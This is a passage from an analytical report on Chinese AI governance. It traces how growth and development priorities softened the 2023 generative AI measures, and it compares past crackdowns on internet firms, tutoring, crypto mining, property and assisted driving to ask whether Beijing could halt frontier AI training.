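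Growth targets did not stop the central government from telling officials in writing that they may slow AI down. But the buffer period is voluntary, and the government gave no figure for the pace. In the same document, it tells officials to press on with AI Plus and to use state investment funds to support AI companies, so a mayor could cite the document to defend almost any decision.

Opinions differ on whether China would put spreading AI or protecting jobs first. Scanlon thinks the fear of unrest could make China less able to spread disruptive AI than outsiders assume. Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, said in Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* that adoption seemed to rank above preventing job losses. A government adviser told The Economist that the Party would put its technological goals first if it had to choose. Xi may have to choose sooner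 than he would like because he has warned against "welfarism", which makes the government reluctant to let AI displace workers and then support them with generous benefits. The remaining options are retraining, which Sheehan doubts will be enough, and slowing the replacement of workers.

Sheehan has also heard that the NDRC, which has to worry about employment as well as growth, is becoming more concerned about AI, though he treats this as rumour. If it is true, the ministry most likely to oppose a limit on AI might support one that saved jobs. Such a limit would apply to robotaxis, delivery vehicles and office agents, where it would conflict with the AI Plus targets. It would not stop a laboratory from training a more capable model, and a halt on training would not protect the jobs of drivers whom existing robotaxis can replace.

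## How the priority on development has loosened AI rules

If its commitments to growth and AI leadership constrain the Chinese government, strict AI rules should weaken as they pass through the ministries. This happened to China's first rules on generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a demanding draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 13 July, the CAC and six other agencies published a much milder final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect that August.

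### The April draft and the July measures

The table compares DigiChina's translation of the draft with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | July measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take "effective measures" to make it more so |
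| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Scope | Generative AI for "the public", a term the draft leaves undefined | The same, but with an exemption for organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Warnings, then suspension or termination of the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, then suspension |
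| Promoting innovation | One article of general support | Three articles, covering applications, chips, shared compute and public training data, with a promise of "tolerant and cautious" regulation |

The draft's accuracy rules were practically impossible to obey. A chatbot that answered ten million questions a day with 99.9% accuracy would have broken them 10,000 times a day. The rule on training data was no easier to follow, because developers rely on text from the open internet. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that the draft would have set Chinese companies back by months. The companies built their early models on foreign ones such as Meta's Llama, whose training data came from sites like Reddit and Wikipedia and included material that China censors.

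The CAC also dropped a deadline for retraining models. The draft gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content so that it wouldn't do so again. You Chuanman, who directs a regulation centre at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that this "could be a daunting challenge". The final measures still require companies to correct the model, for example by retraining it, but set no deadline.

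Removing the fine mattered much less. The maximum fine was a fifth of the annual compute spending a company needs to qualify for Shenzhen's training voucher. Both versions also rely on the penalties in China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

The change of scope matters most for frontier AI, but specialists disagree about how large it was. According to a widely used translation, the draft covered all research and development of generative AI. In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng (2023) consider this a misreading and think the draft covered research only where it led to a service for the public. If they are right, the CAC never tried to regulate laboratories' in-house work, and the exemption mostly made an existing limit explicit.

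Inspectors may even have gained some power. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, point out that the draft asked companies only to describe their training data and algorithms. They read the final version as requiring companies to hand over the actual data and algorithms during an inspection.

### Who wanted softer rules

Baidu had the most obvious reason to object, because it had released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to a limited group of users a month before the draft appeared. The Carnegie Endowment found that the company quietly lobbied for changes. Sun and Zeng's list of those whose views seem to have had influence also includes the phone maker Xiaomi, four companies known for face recognition (SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk) and research institutes under the industry ministry.

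The draft measures required a security assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public. Scholars held roundtables and published suggested amendments. A group of seven proposed requiring assessments only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and the final measures contain that limit.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) joined after the Cyberspace Administration of China had written the draft alone. Library of Congress' *China* (2023) lists the NDRC second among the signatories, but this is weaker evidence of its influence than the Carnegie Endowment suggests, because the State Council normally lists its ministries in a fixed order that also puts the NDRC before education, science, industry and public security.

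The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the ministry responsible for growth, signed the final measures, which matters because it now has a formal part in enforcing the Cyberspace Administration of China's rules. The measures name the "reform and development" departments among those that must supervise generative AI. The agencies also added the law on scientific and technological progress to the measures' legal basis. *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023) reports that, a day before the measures were published, Premier Li Qiang had met leading internet companies and the NDRC had endorsed several of their technology projects.

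None of this proves that the NDRC overruled the CAC. Sun and Zeng date the CAC's internal approval of the final version to 23 May 2023, only 13 days after the consultation closed. The CAC may have given way to other ministries by then, or accepted that companies and scholars were right about the accuracy rules. No public record shows who asked for which change.

The pressure to loosen the rules also seems to have come more from events than from plans. The Carnegie Endowment stresses the shock of ChatGPT, American limits on chip exports and a weak economy, with youth unemployment reaching 21.3% in June 2023. It doesn't attribute the softer rules to the 2017 plan's deadline of 2030. The case is therefore stronger evidence that weak growth and rivalry can loosen rules than that the plan's targets can do so.

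### The NDRC's check on new rules

The NDRC assesses the economic effects of new regulations through a procedure the Party calls an evaluation of "macro-policy orientation consistency". This procedure can't explain why the generative AI rules were softened, because the Party's leaders didn't call for extending it to non-economic policies until December 2023, after the softening.

It could easily weaken a future safety rule, though. Suppose the CAC proposed that every frontier model wait 60 days for tests before release. Laboratories could tell the assessors how much they would lose in sales over those two months. The CAC would have no comparable figure for the value of preventing an accident that might never happen.

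The assessors check whether a rule fits the direction the leadership has set. The procedure is a real obstacle for the CAC when it acts alone, but Xi could overcome it with little difficulty. If the Politburo made control of frontier AI part of that direction, the same procedure would work against a ministry that wanted to relax the tests.

### The general AI law

China has announced work on a general AI law repeatedly since 2023 without passing one.

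- In 2023 the State Council put preparing a draft among its priorities, according to Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023).
- In 2024 it planned to send the draft to the legislature's standing committee that year, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024).
- In 2025 the committee listed the law only as a preliminary project, according to BABL AI's *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*.
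- In March 2026 Zhao Leji, the committee's chairman, promised more research on AI legislation, as MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026) reported.
- In May 2026 the State Council named 42 draft laws that it would submit or prepare, and none of them was about AI. The translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) includes a preface that nevertheless promises to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for AI's healthy development.

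The promises continued into the autumn. On 3 November 2026 the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng said China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive law and on safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Caixin, a financial news outlet, noted that the country still had no dedicated AI law. Three days later the standing committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities, and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

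The Carnegie Endowment sees the original delay as part of the turn towards development after ChatGPT. Jiang Tianjiao, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, similarly told The New York Times that China doesn't want strict rules, "especially hard law", to discourage companies from innovating. That may well explain the delay in 2023 and 2024, but it is less convincing for 2026, when the NDRC itself was asking for the law. Its spokesman, Jiang Yi, had already called for faster work on it that summer, according to now財經's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. The NDRC may expect the law to promote the industry as much as restrain it.

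Officials may also feel little urgency, because narrower rules already cover much of what a broader law would. In April 2026 the law firm Han Kun surveyed the rules issued since 2022, from those on recommendation algorithms to those on chatbots that imitate people, and judged that the regulatory system had largely taken shape. Agencies can write and revise such rules faster than the legislature can amend a law.

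Under China's licensing law, a ministry can't create a new kind of licence by its own rule, so a licence for large training runs would need a law or at least an act of the State Council. A model law that Chinese legal scholars put forward in April 2024, as described by Akin Gump, would require a licence for AI activities on a "negative list" and only registration for the rest. If the government adopted that design and put large training runs on the list, regulators could refuse individual runs. The State Council could also create such a licence without waiting for the legislature, so the lack of a law would delay a determined leadership by months at most.

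### Whether the leniency is deliberate

The day after the final measures came out, the magazine Caijing published Zhang Linghan's analysis under a title describing failure to develop as the greatest threat to security. Her argument makes development part of security (*anquan*), so an official who delays a model can be accused of endangering the security that the delay was meant to protect. The argument is powerful inside a bureaucracy because it doesn't require anyone to deny that AI is risky.

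The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the line to support her broader argument that Chinese AI regulation is strategically lenient. The measures impose many duties, but many of these only repeat existing law. For example, the measures forbid companies to infringe intellectual property when training a model, but don't define what counts as infringement. In her view, the measures protect the public very little and mainly signal to investors, regulators and judges that the state wants the industry to grow. An agency or court that reads about "tolerant and cautious" regulation will hesitate to be strict.

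She gives several reasons for this leniency. The Chinese state makes AI policy, but it also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. American export controls have made the state more anxious to keep up. The economy was weak when the rules came out, and AI's harms had not yet threatened political stability. Only the first reason is strictly lock-in, because it arises from the state's own past investments. The last reason implies that leniency would end if the leadership came to see AI as a threat to its rule.

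Beijing may have planned less than the word "strategy" suggests. Zhang herself describes the final measures as a compromise after intense negotiations inside the government, and the CAC is unlikely to have published such a harsh draft if leniency had been the plan from the start. But officials can turn an unplanned compromise into policy once they see that it works, and the agencies have since kept the exemption for in-house work.

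Zhang also thinks the approach is dangerous. It gives companies a short-term advantage over foreign rivals, but the rules fall behind the technology, which could lead to accidents or even disasters. The University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang* summarises her worry that top policymakers might not see the full harm until it is too late to reverse. That would be a serious problem even in a country whose leaders were willing to act on every warning.

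### Confidence, growth and the grip on technology

A July 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper describes the softer rules as one phase of a cycle in which Beijing tightens control when China's technology and economy both look strong and loosens it when both look weak. The paper divides recent history into four periods.

| Period | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economic growth | AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
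| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | About 6.5% a year | Very few |
| 2020 to late 2022 | High, especially in face recognition | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Strict rules on algorithms and deepfakes, alongside a crackdown on technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI |
| Since early 2025 | Restored by DeepSeek | Weak | Unsettled when the paper appeared |

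The middle two periods generally fit well. The CAC also registered generative AI services much faster as the third period went on, from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024.

The first period fits the theory poorly. Growth was steady and Chinese start-ups attracted 48% of the world's equity investment in AI in 2017, yet Beijing regulated very little. Low technological confidence could explain this, but that would mean growth was already favoring regulation while low confidence discouraged it, and that confidence mattered more. A simpler explanation is that there was little to regulate before hundreds of millions of people were using apps run by algorithms.

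The timing within the periods also fits the theory poorly. Three agencies issued the deepfake rules on 25 November 2022, in a year of very weak growth. The CAC then wrote its harsh draft on generative AI when both of the theory's causes should have made it lenient. The theory seems to describe the policy the whole government eventually adopts better than what the CAC initially wants.

In the fourth period, China has had both strong models and a weak economy for almost two years. In mid-2026 Jiang said that AI-related industries were growing by more than 30% a year, while one of his NDRC colleagues said the economy as a whole still faced difficulties. If growth were the stronger influence on the rules, they should have stayed loose.

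China's AI rules have mostly become tighter, but in narrow areas. In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and four other agencies issued measures on companion chatbots, which a University of Cologne (2026) blog describes as the first national rules of their kind. That July, the CAC released a draft law on online bullying, including bullying with AI (AsiaOne, *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse*, 2026). Meanwhile, the government kept promoting AI throughout the economy and left a general AI law unfinished.

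This record partly supports the idea that confidence leads to tighter control. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment expected "imminent regulatory action" after Xi warned the Politburo about AI's risks in April 2025. In the same DigiChina forum, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, doubted that the warning would speed up rules that standards bodies had already scheduled. Regulation did move in the direction Singer expected, but Wagner and Zhou were right to be cautious about its pace.

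Another explanation that fits at least as well is that Chinese regulators tend to act after the public has seen someone get hurt. Sun and Zeng trace the earlier rules on algorithms and deepfakes to scandals over fraud, fake news and teenagers' internet use. The New York Times reports that regulators slowed approvals for self-driving systems after a car using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode crashed in March 2025 and killed three students. Carmakers had already begun preparing for mass production. In August 2026 legislators reviewed a traffic safety bill with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

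If Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel confident, they could restrain frontier AI laboratories once these catch up with American ones, but if they tighten it in response to visible harm, they might wait for an accident however confident they feel. Four periods are too few to show which explanation is right, and outsiders infer the leaders' confidence partly from the policies it is supposed to explain.

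### What survived the loosening

The strongest objection is that the generative AI measures are weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a catastrophic danger. The agencies softened rules about content and liability. The draft contained no limit on models that could help with a cyberattack or escape human control, so the priority on development did not cause one to be dropped. Dropping a requirement to be accurate every time is also quite different from dropping a test that a careful laboratory could pass.

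The final measures kept the registration and security assessment requirements for services that could influence public opinion. Jia and Wang noticed that they no longer explicitly required companies to complete these steps before launch. In practice, the companies sought approval, and eleven had it by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect.

The ban on politically forbidden content survived as well. Companies lobbied successfully against the accuracy rules, but they still had to uphold "core socialist values", and the final version extended that duty to users. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that officials felt able to relax other rules partly because a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a mistake does less damage to the Party's control than a post that millions of people share. The Party kept the rule it considered vital, and it might also keep a limit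 on frontier AI if its leaders came to fear losing control of the technology as much as they fear losing control of public opinion.

However, a frontier rule would start with less support. The CAC grew out of the propaganda system and has censored the internet for years, so rules on political content have a powerful ministry behind them. No equally powerful ministry has built its reputation on preventing AI catastrophes. The exemption for in-house work would also become a problem, because a laboratory could use an unassessed model to design the next one.

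## Cases in which Beijing overrode its own development goals

Since 2020 the Chinese government has deliberately shrunk or restricted several industries that it had encouraged. If its commitments to growth were binding, it would likely have avoided these decisions, or failed to enforce them once companies and local governments resisted.

### Internet companies

The Chinese state helped its internet industry grow by keeping out most large Western competitors and promoting online business under a campaign called Internet Plus, the model for AI Plus. In 2017 the science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to lead national AI platforms.

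On 3 November 2020, regulators suspended the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Ant had expected to raise about $37 billion. In April 2021, the market regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. That July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi, two days after its shares began trading in New York, and then ordered app stores to remove its app. State bodies also took board seats at some technology companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie thinks that strong growth and high technology valuations made the economic harm from the campaign look tolerable.

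Beijing froze video game approvals with little effort. Companies need a licence for each game, and officials approved none for nine months, until April 2022. Tencent, the world's largest games company, received its first licence in 18 months that November, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Chinese tech giant Tencent granted first video game licence in 18 months* (2022). The CAC could hold up new public AI models in the same way, without a new law, by delaying approval of developers' filings.

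Local governments did not openly defend the companies. In August 2021 the Party began a corruption investigation into Zhou Jiangyong, the Party secretary of Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, and the city told about 25,000 officials to review their business ties for conflicts of interest. The announcements did not mention Alibaba, but they gave officials a strong reason not to defend local technology companies.

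The campaign wound down as the economy weakened. The Politburo promised in April 2022 to support internet platforms, and Didi's app returned to app stores in January 2023. The large companies survived, and Alibaba went on to build some of China's best AI models. It's unclear whether the crackdown left China less prepared for ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but leaders who suspect it did will be warier of cracking down on AI laboratories.

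### School tutoring

The tutoring ban was harsher because it removed an industry's main source of income. On 24 July 2021, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council ordered companies that taught school subjects for profit to become non-profits or close, and barred them from raising money on stock markets. Beijing wanted to reduce pressure on children and costs for parents.

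Estimates of the market's size in 2019 range from $100 billion to $300 billion, which would be 0.7% to 2.1% of that year's GDP. (These are sales, so the industry's true contribution to GDP was smaller.) The biggest companies shrank very quickly:

- The market value of five listed firms fell from $118.5 billion in February 2021 to $7.7 billion in January 2022, according to Class Central's *200K Layoffs, $100B Lost*. Some of the loss came before the ban, because investors expected tighter rules and a failed American fund had to sell shares in one of the firms.
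- New Oriental, one of the largest, laid off 60,000 people and lost 80% of its operating income, according to Cornell Policy Review's *The Chinese Double Reduction Policy*.

In *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated the wider damage. Every city faced the ban, so they compared cities with many school-age children, where tutoring had been a bigger business, with cities that had fewer. For every additional 10,000 children, a city lost 50 more education job openings a month. Scaled up to the whole country, this implies more than 3 million lost openings in four months and at least 11 billion yuan of lost value-added tax in 18 months. The national totals are rough, and they count job openings rather than jobs. Although the government wanted more arts and sports schools, these also suffered, partly because many belonged to people who also owned academic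 tutoring firms.

Beijing accepted these losses while millions of graduates were looking for work. The lost tax was little more than 0.1% of the value-added tax collected in those 18 months, so city governments had much less reason to resist than the companies did.

Parents resisted by hiring tutors privately. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy*, surveyed households and measured enforcement in each city by counting official documents and news articles containing certain keywords. They found that stricter enforcement raised the share of children with tutors and the amount families spent, mostly because parents switched from classes to individual lessons. The poorest quarter of households couldn't switch, and their children's results got worse. The keyword count may partly measure publicity rather than inspections, but parents and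 teachers describe the same switch. A mother in Shanghai told Reuters, in a report carried by Taipei Times (2024), that a private tutor could cost 800 yuan a class. Some schools taught behind closed curtains or renamed mathematics "logical thinking".

Accounts differ on how far Beijing then relented. Reuters, which interviewed eight industry figures and two analysts, found "tacit consent" for the tutoring industry to grow again. Licences for extracurricular tutoring centres rose by 11.4% in the first half of 2024, and one executive said inspections had become much less frequent. Claudia Wang of the consultancy Oliver Wyman attributed the change to very high youth unemployment. Trivium China's *False hope* (2024) rejected the idea of a revival, because the State Council's support that August was for subjects such as art and music, which the ban had never covered. Trivium attributed the remaining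 academic tutoring to a black market too scattered to police cheaply.

Trivium is right about the text of the tutoring ban. The education ministry's draft rules of February 2024 set out how to manage the industry, with articles on licensing, prices and penalties, according to China Briefing's *China's New Draft Regulations for After-School Tutoring*. But Reuters' evidence is about enforcement, which can weaken without any change in the text. Officials might likewise leave a strict AI rule unchanged but inspect less often once they needed the jobs.

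A limit on using AI would be much easier to evade than a limit on training it. A company could run a banned agent with only a modest server and a copy of the model, much as a teacher can give banned lessons in a living room. Training a frontier model takes thousands of well-connected chips and, like cryptocurrency mining, a great deal of electricity, so the mining ban is a better guide than the tutoring ban to how a halt on training would go.

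### Cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners run halls of specialised computers to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the first to solve it earns new coins. Poor regions with spare electricity welcomed them. Some local governments gave them cheap power and tax breaks, often under the label of data centres or cloud computing.

On 21 May 2021, a State Council committee on financial stability announced a crackdown on virtual currency mining. China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that in June Sichuan, a south-western province with abundant hydropower, listed 26 suspected mining projects for closure, following similar moves in Inner Mongolia, Qinghai and Yunnan. In September, 11 national bodies led by the NDRC banned new projects, ordered existing ones to close in stages, and prohibited subsidies and electricity supply for mining. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown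 on virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that higher-level governments would take the ban on new mines into account when assessing local governments' energy saving.

The NDRC also told provinces to charge remaining cryptocurrency mines at least 0.3 yuan more per kilowatt-hour. Sichuan added 2 yuan to a normal commercial price of about 0.7, nearly quadrupling it. Courts later refused to enforce mining contracts, so a miner cheated by a supplier could not sue for the lost income.

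Michel Rauchs of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research group, estimated China's share of world Bitcoin mining before the ban. He used data from four mining pools (groups of miners who share their winnings) that had about 37% of the network's computing power. The centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) extended the estimates to January 2022. The two latest figures come from Hashrate Index, an industry data service, and aren't strictly comparable with the Cambridge estimates.

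| Date | China's share of Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| October 2025 | 14% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% |

China's share of mining capacity had fallen by well over a third before the ban, so the ban doesn't explain the whole decline. The reported fall to zero is also misleading. The Cambridge researchers think it very unlikely that miners could have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in a month, and suspect that many had never stopped and were using foreign internet addresses to hide their location.

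Still, the ban certainly closed a lot of mines. Miners can disguise their location, but that doesn't change the network's total speed, which fell to 57 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second on 27 June 2021, five weeks after the announcement. By late December it had recovered to 194, close to the level before the ban, because miners had moved abroad. A single day's estimate is noisy, so the true drop was probably smaller than these figures suggest, but still very large.

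Some mining has since returned. A Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) found miners building new projects in Xinjiang, in the far west, where there is more power than the grid can carry away. A source at an equipment maker said that local governments had also helped by over-investing in data centres, which left spare electricity and computing power. Philpot (2026) estimates in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* that Chinese miners ran at 115 exahashes per second in mid-2026, compared with about 40 implied by the Cambridge figures for January 2022. The 2026 figure was down 8% in a year, which Philpot attributes to enforcement in Xinjiang. More efficient machines explain some of the increase since 2022, but five years of prohibition haven't ended mining in China.

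#### The Party chief of Fuzhou

Xiao Yi, the Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, went further than any other known official in protecting a banned computing business. In 2017 he led a delegation to Germany and helped arrange a $1.69 billion "supercomputer" centre that turned out to be a cryptocurrency mine, according to TechNode's *Corrupt Chinese official case offers clues on the country's crypto mining ban* (2021).

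Xiao gave miners money and electricity until 2021. Shen (2023) reports in *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes* that the mining used a tenth of the city's power. State television said that Xiao had presented the company as a model of the digital economy and told it to "put up a performance" when other officials came to inspect. The Party expelled him in November 2021, and a court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023 for abuse of power and for taking about 125 million yuan in bribes.

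A local leader passed off one of the city's largest users of electricity as something else for about four years. A laboratory and a friendly mayor could try to disguise a training run in the same way, and more easily, because AI training does happen in data centres. The leader's prison sentence should make other mayors cautious, though the bribes alone could have brought a very long term. By June 2022 Shanghai's economic commission was requiring data-centre operators to check their own sites and sign a pledge not to mine or let their customers mine. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. With a few changes, the pledge could also cover unlicensed training runs.

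Bitcoin mining machines hardly need to communicate, so their owners can evade a ban by scattering them among small sites, which wouldn't work for a frontier AI training run. But anyone can follow the Bitcoin network's total computing speed from day to day, and nobody publishes a comparable figure for AI training, so Beijing and foreign governments would have a harder time judging whether a halt was working.

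### Property

Property was the only one of these industries big enough to threaten the whole economy. The State Council called it a pillar industry in 2003. The economists Kenneth Rogoff and Yuanchen Yang estimated in 2020 that property and the industries that supply it made up about 29% of GDP, though narrower definitions produce a much smaller share. Local governments earned 8.7 trillion yuan from selling land in 2021.

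In August 2020 the central bank and the housing ministry gave large developers three limits, which became known as the "three red lines":

- Liabilities, not counting customers' advance payments, could be no more than 70% of assets.
- Debt minus cash could be no more than shareholders' equity.
- Cash had to cover short-term debt.

A developer that met all three limits could increase its debt by up to 15% a year. The allowance fell to 10% for a developer that broke one limit and 5% for one that broke two. A developer that broke all three could borrow only to replace loans that fell due. Many developers had relied on new borrowing to finish homes they had already sold, so a freeze soon left them short of cash.

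Evergrande, one of the largest developers, broke all three limits and defaulted in December 2021. Property investment fell by 10% in 2022, and that summer buyers at hundreds of unfinished projects threatened to stop paying their mortgages. Some local governments had their own companies buy land at auctions. This propped up recorded sales but didn't replace the lost income, because the governments were largely paying themselves. Land revenue had fallen to 4.9 trillion yuan by 2024.

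In November 2022, 27 months after the borrowing limits, the central bank and the banking regulator issued 16 measures to help developers, including loan extensions. The measures came too late to prevent the slump that was still holding back growth in 2025. The limits weren't the only cause of the slump. China had built too many homes, its population was shrinking and the pandemic had hurt incomes, so the housing market would probably have fallen eventually.

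### Assisted driving

Beijing tightened its rules on assisted driving even though it wants more of the technology. This is the only case here that involves AI. The tighter rules followed a crash on 29 March 2025, in which a Xiaomi car hit a barrier on an expressway in Anhui province seconds after its driver took back control from the assistance system.

The industry ministry called in carmakers 18 days later, on 16 April, and told them to stop advertising assistance features as "autonomous driving" and to stop testing unfinished software on customers. It also required them to get approval before sending certain software updates to cars. In September 2025 the ministry published draft compulsory safety standards, which it proposed to start applying in 2027.

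The carmakers complied, at least in their advertising, and the ministry didn't stop them from developing better systems. In December 2025 it gave permits to two models that can drive themselves in limited conditions, one at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing traffic and the other at up to 80 km/h on certain Beijing roads. Wider approval remained slow in 2026, while legislators considered the traffic safety bill.

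Beijing tightened the rules on an AI product while continuing to promote it, even though the economy was weak. Beijing gave up little by doing this. A car advertised more modestly still counts as a smart terminal under AI Plus, and the rules applied to Tesla as well as to Chinese companies, so they gave foreign carmakers no obvious advantage in China. The measures resemble pre-release testing more than a halt. They also came after people had died in crashes on public roads, where anyone could film the wreckage.

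### What the cases have in common with frontier AI

The table has no GDP figure for the internet companies because the crackdown targeted a few firms and practices rather than a whole sector. The mining figure of about $7.6 billion a year assumes 900 new coins a day, a price of $50,000 per coin and a Chinese share of 46%.

| Case | Strategic status | Share of GDP | Local revenue at stake | Foreign rival | Duration |
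|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet companies | Favoured; some firms led AI platforms | No clear figure | Taxes in a few rich cities | Mostly kept out of China | About two years |
| Tutoring | None | 0.7–2.1%, by sales | At least 11 billion yuan of VAT in 18 months, national and local | None | Since July 2021, with looser enforcement by 2024 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | None | About 0.04% | Power sales in poorer regions | American miners | Since mid-2021 |
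| Property | Pillar of growth | Up to 29%, with suppliers | 8.7 trillion yuan of land sales in 2021 | None | 27 months before broad relief |
| Assisted driving | Part of AI Plus | A feature of cars, not a sector | Very little | Tesla | Since April 2025 |

These cases leave little doubt that Beijing can stop a business quickly. It halted Ant's listing two days before it was due, closed most large mines within about five weeks, and ended the main business of listed tutoring companies with a single order. Local officials sometimes hid violations, but no province openly refused to obey. A halt on frontier training would involve fewer companies than any of these campaigns except the one against internet platforms.

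Whether Beijing would use this power on AI laboratories is much less certain. Beijing had never described tutoring, mining or apartment building as a contest for world leadership, as it has AI. The companies in the internet crackdown did matter to China's AI plans, but regulators targeted their lending, market power and handling of data, and left their AI research alone. Beijing acted in all five cases, so they don't show how often officials proposed a restriction and dropped it because of its cost.

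China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining shifted business to the United States, whose share of world Bitcoin mining rose from 16.8% in April 2021 to 37.8% in January 2022. Chinese leaders seem not to have minded, because they thought mining contributed little to the economy. They would mind a great deal if American laboratories made a similar gain in AI.

The timing also weakens the comparison. Beijing took its harshest decisions in 2020 and 2021, when exports were booming and the economy was recovering from the first lockdowns. It eased the internet campaign and the property limits in 2022, after growth had faltered, and enforcement against tutoring loosened as youth unemployment became a worry. Frontier laboratories would know this history, so if Beijing ordered a halt, they might keep their staff and computing clusters together until the next downturn, and their investors might fund them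 while they waited.

However, the mining ban, which cost the economy least, has lasted longest without official relief. Models and software frameworks, at about 0.06% of GDP, are much closer in size to mining than to property. If Beijing eases restrictions mainly because of their economic cost, a limit on frontier training could last for years. The danger to such a limit would come from rivalry, and none of these cases shows how Beijing behaves when a restriction helps the United States win something Chinese leaders badly want.

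### Whether Beijing would sacrifice growth itself

The property crackdown is the best evidence that growth targets don't rule out restraint. Chinese leaders limited the property sector, the largest source of local government revenue, and kept the limits in place through Evergrande's default. In 2022 the economy grew by 3.1% against a target of about 5.5%, and pandemic lockdowns caused much of the shortfall. Xi still began a third term as Party leader that October. Property reduced growth by about two percentage points in 2025, roughly 20 times the 0.1 points that China might lose by halting frontier training.

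The reasons for the limits also resemble the case for restraint in AI. Officials thought that property developers' debts could cause a financial crisis, and chose to give up some growth to avoid a disaster later. They acted before any large developer had collapsed, which counts against the view that Beijing acts only after visible harm. But they had studied property crashes in Japan and the United States, and could measure the danger from developers' balance sheets. There has been no AI catastrophe to study, and there is no agreed measure that would warn of one.

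The leadership also probably didn't knowingly choose a slump of this size. The generous allowance for healthy developers suggests that it expected to slow the industry's borrowing while construction continued. When the damage spread, it tried to reverse course but couldn't bring buyers back. A leader could conclude that China can survive a severe loss of growth, or that a restriction that looks manageable in advance may get out of control.

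## How far safety has been written into the same plans

Chinese officials say that AI development and restraint advance together, so a safety rule helps to carry out the plans. One of the core principles of the 15th Five-Year Plan is that China should "consolidate security in the course of development and pursue development in a secure environment", in EUCLERA's translation. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi compared AI to a fine steed that should gallop "with both speed and stability", according to the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026).

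Some of the lock-in would weaken if officials acted on the plans' safety passages. If a ministry objected that a limit on training went against the plan, the CAC could reply that the plan also requires safety. The strength of that reply would depend on how specific the safety passages are and whether anyone has to carry them out.

### The safety passages in the plans

Most of the current wording goes back to a Politburo study session in April 2025. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented" risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, specialists disagreed about how significant this was. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that Chinese leaders had never called AI risks unprecedented, and that the official summary gave safety a full paragraph instead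 of the usual sentence or two. But leaders had been asking for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI since 2018, and Chinese ethics guidelines had mentioned similar warning systems in 2021. Wagner and Zhou concluded that Xi had given the existing policy more emphasis without changing its direction.

Helen Toner of CSET saw even less change. The summary didn't mention large language models, agents or general AI, and the expert who briefed the Politburo worked on computer vision and pattern recognition.

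Four months later, the State Council repeated Xi's call for monitoring, warning and emergency response in the last of the AI Plus programme's eight supporting measures. The risks it named were black-box models (whose reasoning people can't follow), hallucinations and algorithmic bias. These are mostly reasons a hospital or factory might hesitate to buy AI. Officials could deal with all of them without slowing a frontier laboratory, and doing so would probably help the government reach its adoption targets.

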